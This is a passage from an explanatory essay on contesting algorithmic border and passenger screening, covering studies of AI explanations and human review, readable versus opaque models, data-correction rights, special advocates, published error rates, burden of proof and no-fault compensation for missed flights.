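On book reviews, highlighting the AI's reasons improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* suggests this may be because most people could spot the AI's mistakes in this task without help. After seeing some obvious errors, they may have learned to rely on it less. The workers also found out after every answer whether they had been right, whereas a border official who wrongly confirms a flag may never find out.

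Earlier studies listed in the paper had more positive results. In one, people trying to identify deceptive reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone, barely better than chance, and 74.6 per cent of the time with the AI's help. Explanations contributed to such gains, but the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers. If an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it will tend to improve their results.

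An explanation that seems harmless in a laboratory could do real damage in passenger screening, where most flags can be wrong. Suppose an explanation makes reviewers accept an extra 50 out of every 1,000 results, regardless of whether the results are right. With an AI that is right 84 per cent of the time, 42 of those would be right and 8 wrong. In the earlier calculation where the system flagged one innocent passenger in a thousand, only 1 per cent of flags were right, so 49 or 50 of the extra 50 people whom reviewers passed on to the police would be innocent.

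The clearest benefit of explanations for passengers so far is better understanding. Molaei and colleagues' written accounts of car crashes improved people's quiz scores, but those accounts were based on experts' notes and could include facts that viewers had missed. An explanation generated from a model's inputs can't supply those facts if the inputs are wrong.

People in the beer review experiment also did just as well with only the AI's confidence as with an explanation, so something simpler than an explanation may work as well. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that a model's uncertainty about a decision isn't really an explanation but can help someone argue that the decision should be overturned. For example, a traveller's lawyer would want to know if an agency's model was only 55 per cent sure about the traveller.

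Stated confidence can be misleading, though. The AI for the review tasks initially gave confidence levels that didn't match how often it was right, and the researchers had to correct this before the experiment. Confidence also doesn't help with a false cash entry, since the invented formula gives that booking 80 points without any uncertainty.

### Can people correct a computer without explanations?

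*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that officials are unlikely to catch wrong decisions using their own judgment, without explanations, even when they have real discretion and don't just approve whatever the computer suggests. Drawing on several experiments, it reports that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people typically misjudge when to depart from it, discounting accurate advice and relying on inaccurate advice. Officials may also feel less responsible for a decision when part of the work is automated.

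Involving a human can make automated decisions less accurate. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an experiment in which 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, predicted other people's scores on a maths test from short profiles. In the original 2022 paper, 66 per cent preferred an algorithm's recommendation to an equally accurate human one when they had to hand over the decision completely. Keeping a human in the loop raised that preference by 7 percentage points but reduced accuracy.

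These findings cast some doubt on human review, which DHS and the CJEU both rely on heavily to protect travellers. But reviewers in experiments like these usually have only the material the computer had, whereas an officer at a gate can ask for the ticket receipt or look at a wedding invitation. Officials also removed 88 people from the American watchlist after rechecking their files, which shows that review can change results, although GAO's figures don't measure how many mistakes the officials missed.

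A desk reviewer who sees only the booking has less of this advantage. The laboratory results seem a fairly good guide to that kind of review, and they don't suggest that adding a SHAP list would make up for the disadvantage.

### What a trial with real appeals would measure

Nobody in these experiments contested a real decision about themselves. Kim was fictional, and neither the beer reviews nor the filmed car crashes had harmed the participants. Many participants were online workers or students, who may read more carefully than someone about to miss a flight, or less carefully than someone who has lost a job over a watchlist entry. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) says that most studies have tested the effect of explanations separately from the right to contest. It argues that people also need to know why an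 organisation built and used the system, which an explanation of one result leaves out.

A government could run a better test on refused travel authorisations by randomly adding an explanation to some of the notices. The other applicants would receive the ordinary notice, which states only the ground for refusal. The explanation could be a list of features, a counterfactual or the data on file. No applicant would receive less information than usual.

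The government would first need to know which refusals were wrong, including those that nobody appealed. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish decisions that are wrong about the facts, as when a university punishes a student who didn't cheat, from decisions that misjudge what the available data warrant. The first kind of error is hard to establish for someone refused as an immigration risk, because a person who never travelled had no chance to show that they would go home on time. Independent examiners could more easily check a random sample of refusals for false data and for conclusions that the data don't support.

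The number of successful appeals means little without this check. The following figures are invented, and each column starts with 1,000 refusals.

| | Ordinary notice | Notice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly refused people who appealed | 20 | 60 |
| Wrongly refused people who won | 10 | 40 |
| Rightly refused people who appealed and lost | 20 | 200 |
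| Share of all appeals that succeeded | 25% | 15% |

With explanations, four times as many wrongly refused people got the decision reversed, though 190 more appeals failed. An agency that looked only at the last row would conclude that explanations encourage hopeless appeals. An agency could also make the opposite mistake and present a fall in complaints as an improvement, when fewer people had appealed because an empty explanation reassured them.

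The trial would need about 200 wrongly refused people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual level of statistical significance, a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share who challenge the refusal and win. If one refusal in ten is wrong, examiners would have to recheck about 2,000 refusals per group to find them. The No Fly List couldn't supply enough cases, since only nine people on it asked for reasons in almost two years.

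Researchers would also need to record when each correction came, because a reversal before departure lets the passenger travel as planned, while one three months later may only help with the next trip. They would also have to check whether the correction had reached the other databases that hold a copy of the entry, and whether the person's next trip went normally.

The agency could test its reviewing officers separately by mixing files with known answers into their ordinary work and attaching explanations to a random half of those files. It would count the wrong flags officers rejected and the right flags they confirmed as two separate figures. One file could be our passenger's booking, with a false cash entry and a card receipt that officers would see only if they asked for it. The agency would then learn whether the explanation made officers more likely to ask.

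## What other safeguards could give passengers recourse?

Even if explanations helped people find more mistakes, passengers would still need ways to get those mistakes corrected. Several other safeguards could help, some of which don't require a post-hoc explanation. How useful each one is depends on what went wrong. Our passenger's record may wrongly say "cash". The passenger may have paid cash but object to the rule. Or the record and the rule may both be sound, but the passenger was just going to a wedding.

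### Models that people can read

An agency wouldn't need a separate explanation if people could understand the model itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models for high-stakes decisions. A post-hoc explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, the agency could use the explanation instead of the model.

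Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three rules is equally accurate. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

Fewer inputs also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks get one entry in a hundred wrong, about 73 per cent of records with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3 per cent of records with three. Such mistakes can be serious. Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, according to Rudin's 2021 slides of the same title.

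With a readable formula, an officer could see that the cash entry accounts for 40 of our passenger's 80 points and ask for the receipt. The officer could also see what the formula leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. An officer who knows that the screening formula doesn't include the purpose of a trip has a reason to look at the wedding invitation.

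A readable rule can still be unfair. The three rules treat every man aged 18 to 20 as a likely offender, and their readability only lets people see this and object.

A simple rule that officials can read doesn't have to be public, and smugglers can probe opaque models too, though critics worry that simple rules are easier to evade. Searching some travellers at random helps in both cases, because buying a ticket early then never guarantees getting through.

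### Do readable models make more mistakes?

Rudin called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as the entries in a booking. Rudin (2025) explains why in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. When chance affects the outcome, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. This doesn't apply to recognising objects in photographs, where the same picture always has the same right answer. So the argument is much stronger for screening bookings than for matching faces.

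"Simple" models here include more than weighted sums. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so the predicted risk can fall with age and then level off. One popular version, the explainable boosting machine, can also include terms for pairs of features, like the one for late purchase and cash in the invented formula. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists this version among the readable models available to lenders.

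*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. But opaque models have improved since. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested many models on four large collections of datasets. CatBoost, in the table below, combines many decision trees. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a network trained on many tables that can make predictions about a new one without further training.

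| Average accuracy | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| Explainable boosting machine (readable) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

The explainable boosting machine scored within a point of CatBoost on three of the four collections, which supports Rudin's argument. But it scored 1.4 to 5.1 points below the foundation model, so there now seems to be a modest trade-off between interpretability and performance.

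Rankings can make the gap between models look larger. The *TabArena* (2025) benchmark uses chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. In *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the top foundation model was 850 points ahead of the best linear model. But these ratings depend on how often a model wins, so a model can build a large lead by winning nearly every time by a small margin.

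None of these results comes from passenger screening. Eisenberg and colleagues trained each model on at most 1,600 cases, while a screening agency has millions of bookings and very few confirmed smugglers. Among 500 million passengers a year, one extra false positive in 10,000 would mean 50,000 more innocent people flagged, so even small differences in accuracy matter to passengers too. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a similar argument from medicine, that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. An agency that relies on this argument should have to show that its opaque model does better on the agency's own data.

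It should also try several readable models before rejecting them. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that none of seven readable methods was consistently best across 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The methods that search for the simplest models took much longer to train, but passengers wouldn't notice the extra training time.

Some new models are only partly readable. Eisenberg and colleagues propose one that uses a foundation model to find similar past cases, then fits a weighted sum to the foundation model's predictions for those cases. Their model came within 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on every collection. Its weights produce the score, but they don't show why the foundation model chose those past cases. Nationality could therefore have a weight of zero and still affect the score by changing which travellers the model compares the passenger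 with.

Three rules also cannot replace a language model that reads social media posts. Leonelli proposes using the language model only to pick out facts, and using a Bayesian network to reason from them. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors linked by stated probabilities, so people could challenge a particular link. This is still only a design, and translating free text into the network's fixed categories is an unsolved problem.

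### Letting passengers check their own data

The false cash entry has a simpler remedy. At online check-in, the airline could show all passengers the data it is about to send to the government and ask them to correct any mistakes. Showing every passenger all of their entries wouldn't reveal which ones matter. The airline could verify our passenger's correction by looking up the card payment. The agency would then have to run the booking through its model again, because correcting the record doesn't remove an existing flag.

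Existing rights of correction are slower and depend on people asking. Under ETIAS, applicants will be able to send a correction request to the central unit at Frontex or to the national unit handling their application. Karaiskou and Vavoula write in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the unit must reply within 30 days and, if it refuses, must give its reasons in writing and explain how to challenge them. That may be too slow for people who need to travel urgently, such as to a funeral. Karaiskou and Vavoula also fear that Frontex will simply pass requests on to the national units.

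Few people use their rights to see, correct or delete the data held about them. Between September 2011 and December 2015, people made only a few dozen requests to see their data in the Visa Information System, the EU's database of visa applications, and even fewer to correct or delete them. Yet the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency found many errors in that database, including misspelt names and wrong nationalities. Only 11 per cent of about 570 visa applicants it interviewed said the application form had told them how their data would be used. Karaiskou and Vavoula add that some people may fear that a request will count against their next application. These are good reasons to show everyone their data automatically.

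Checking the data does nothing for people who object to the rule, or for the wedding guest whose record is correct.

### Outsiders who can run the model

An independent expert with access to the model and the booking can change one entry and run the model again, which a passenger can't do. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* uses this ability to probe the logic of a decision to distinguish accountability from merely receiving information. The expert can reproduce the decision only if the agency keeps the exact version of the model and the data it used.

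This access is most useful against an unfair rule. An expert who changes the nationality in the invented model that adds 30 points for one nationality will see the score fall from 60 to 30, even if the official mentions only the late purchase.

Legal pressure can also get a tool withdrawn. Karaiskou and Vavoula describe how the British government abandoned software that sorted visa applicants by risk after campaigners challenged it in court as discriminatory. New Zealand dropped a tool used for deportations when evidence emerged that it was targeting Indian students. Withdrawing a tool protects later applicants, but it doesn't automatically reopen old cases.

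Experts and judges can examine agencies' rules in private, which addresses the agencies' objection that disclosing them would help criminals. Karaiskou and Vavoula also argue that courts should read the state security exception in the CJEU's ruling on booking data narrowly. On that reading, the exception might cover a profile of terrorists, but general concerns about public security wouldn't be enough to invoke it. If courts agree, an ETIAS applicant who sues over a rule about overstaying should be able to see that rule.

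### Lawyers who can see secret evidence

When evidence does stay secret, the judge who reads it usually hears only from the government's lawyers about it, as happened in Khalid's case. Since the late 1990s, Britain has used security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to read the secret file and argue for the excluded person in a closed hearing. Canada has a similar system for some deportation cases. In appeals against its no-fly list, the Federal Court has appointed cleared lawyers to test the secret evidence, though formally they assist the court. In the 2014 American ruling on the No Fly List, Brown also suggested disclosing evidence to cleared lawyers as one option.

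The main weakness is that special advocates generally need permission to discuss the case with the person after reading the file. Suppose an informant says that our wedding guest met a smuggler on 3 May. Without permission, the advocate can ask whether the informant is reliable but can't ask the passenger where they were that day, and so might miss an alibi such as a hospital stay.

A summary of the accusation partly solves this problem, because the person can respond to it before the advocate sees the rest. In 2006 Britain refused to admit ZZ, a French and Algerian national, for national security reasons. Special advocates took part in the closed hearings, but the CJEU ruled in 2013 that ZZ was still entitled to know the essence of the grounds for refusing him. The ruling concerned the rights of EU citizens, so it doesn't automatically protect other travellers.

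It is hard to measure how many mistakes special advocates catch, because the hearings are secret. Special advocates would be far too slow for a traveller at the gate, but the expense seems easier to justify for a No Fly listing, which can last for years.

### Publishing error rates for each group

A passenger who thinks a rule is unfair needs figures about many travellers. An agency could publish how many people it screened and flagged from each group, and how many of those flags were correct. An independent auditor could check the figures without releasing the rules.

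Such figures need careful reading. Suppose a million people travel from each of two countries, and a system catches every smuggler but also flags one innocent traveller in 1,000.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers, all flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Innocent travellers flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 9% | 5% |

Innocent people from both countries run the same risk of being stopped, but a flag is about half as likely to be right for a traveller from Country Y. The agency could make flags equally reliable by flagging fewer innocent people from Y, but then an innocent person's risk of being stopped would depend on their nationality. Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that several common measures of fairness can't all hold at once when the underlying rates differ. An agency should therefore publish the counts and say which kind of equality it aims for.

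Counts of smugglers are also unreliable if officers find smugglers only among the people they choose to search. Random searches would correct this, but slowly. If one ordinary traveller in 100,000 is smuggling, officers would find about five smugglers in half a million random searches. Measuring how often the system flags innocent people from each group is much quicker.

Post-hoc explanations are still useful to auditors. *Towards algorithm auditing* notes that developers can use them to find faults and unfair decisions. Popoola and Sheppard propose a six-step audit that compares both outcomes and explanations across groups. In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who differ only in their group, but counts debt more heavily against one of them. An audit of outcomes alone would miss this difference. An auditor could similarly run SHAP on thousands of bookings with a fixed baseline,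 look for features that count more against one nationality, and then test each suspicion by changing the entry.

### Who has to prove what?

Secrecy does less harm to passengers if the operator has to prove its case. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the CJEU held that if employees couldn't tell how their employer had set their wages, and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that its pay system didn't discriminate. EU law on racial discrimination now has a similar rule. But that law doesn't cover differences of treatment based on nationality or the conditions under which non-EU nationals may enter, so it offers little help with border screening.

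A similar duty on screening agencies would make published error rates much more useful to passengers. A passenger could point to a large difference in error rates between groups, and the agency would have to justify the rule. In the case of the false cash entry, the agency would have to obtain the payment record instead of waiting for the passenger to find a card statement.

The wedding guest is a harder case because, if one in 10,000 late cash buyers is a smuggler, the agency could never prove from the profile alone that this passenger is probably smuggling. Requiring that much proof before any search would end searches based on profiles. It makes more sense to require more evidence as the harm increases, with little needed for a short conversation and much more for holding someone until the gate closes. Moving the burden of proof would also change little if courts kept deferring to the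 agency, as they did in Khalid's case.

### Paying for the missed flight

Screening can make a wedding guest miss a flight even when nobody has made a mistake. The record may be right, the rule defensible, and the officer quick and polite. The whole public benefits from screening, so it seems unfair for one innocent traveller to bear the loss.

Compensation without fault already exists for some travel problems. The EU's 2004 regulation on air passenger rights requires airlines to pay a fixed €250 to €600 to passengers they turn away from overbooked flights. It doesn't cover passengers whom airlines refuse on reasonable security grounds or whom officers hold until the plane has left. In 2022 an appeal court in Frankfurt ordered the state to compensate passengers who had arrived in good time but missed their flight because of long waits at security. The court didn't have to find any official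 at fault, because the passengers had made a special sacrifice for the public. The same reasoning could apply to an innocent person whom a computer flagged.

Compensating wrongly flagged passengers who miss their flights would cost little. If all of the estimated 500,000 people wrongly flagged in Europe each year missed a flight and received €400, the total would be €200 million, or 40 cents for each of the 500 million passengers. The real cost would be far lower, because officials clear most wrong hits without the passenger noticing. Paying the compensation from the agency's own budget would also give it a reason to flag fewer innocent people and to question them faster.

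Compensation is also compatible with secrecy, because the agency would only have to confirm that officers delayed someone and then let them go. It wouldn't have to reveal the rule, or even whether a computer was involved. But €400 is poor compensation for missing a wedding, and the payment wouldn't correct the cash entry, so the same passenger could miss the next flight too.

### Before the gate closes

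Most of these safeguards can't save the trip.

| Safeguard | False cash entry | Unfair rule | Innocent wedding guest | In time for the flight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Shows the officer what to check | Reveals the rule to those allowed to see it | Shows what the score leaves out | Yes |
| Checking data at check-in | Corrects it | No help | No help | Yes |
| Expert or court with access | Shows what the entry changed | Can prove it | Little help | Rarely |
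| Special advocate | Can question the record | Can challenge a secret rule | Can test secret evidence | No |
| Published error rates | No help | Provides evidence | No help | No |
| Burden of proof on the agency | Agency must find the receipt | Agency must justify the rule | Agency needs more than a profile | No |
| No-fault compensation | Pays for the loss | Pays for the loss | Pays for the loss | No |

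Agencies have a strong objection to giving every flagged traveller a special advocate, because reviews take time and staff. Checking data is less of a burden, because software can compare a payment entry with the airline's card records in seconds. Agencies could also review flags in order of departure time, so that a passenger whose gate closes in 20 minutes doesn't wait behind someone with a three-hour layover.

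The wedding guest still needs an officer who will listen. An agency could contact some flagged travellers the day before departure and ask about the trip, but that would warn any smugglers among them. The wedding guest also bought the ticket less than a day ahead, so there may be no time to make contact. If the questioning can't finish before boarding closes, arranging a seat on the next flight may be the most useful thing the officer can do.
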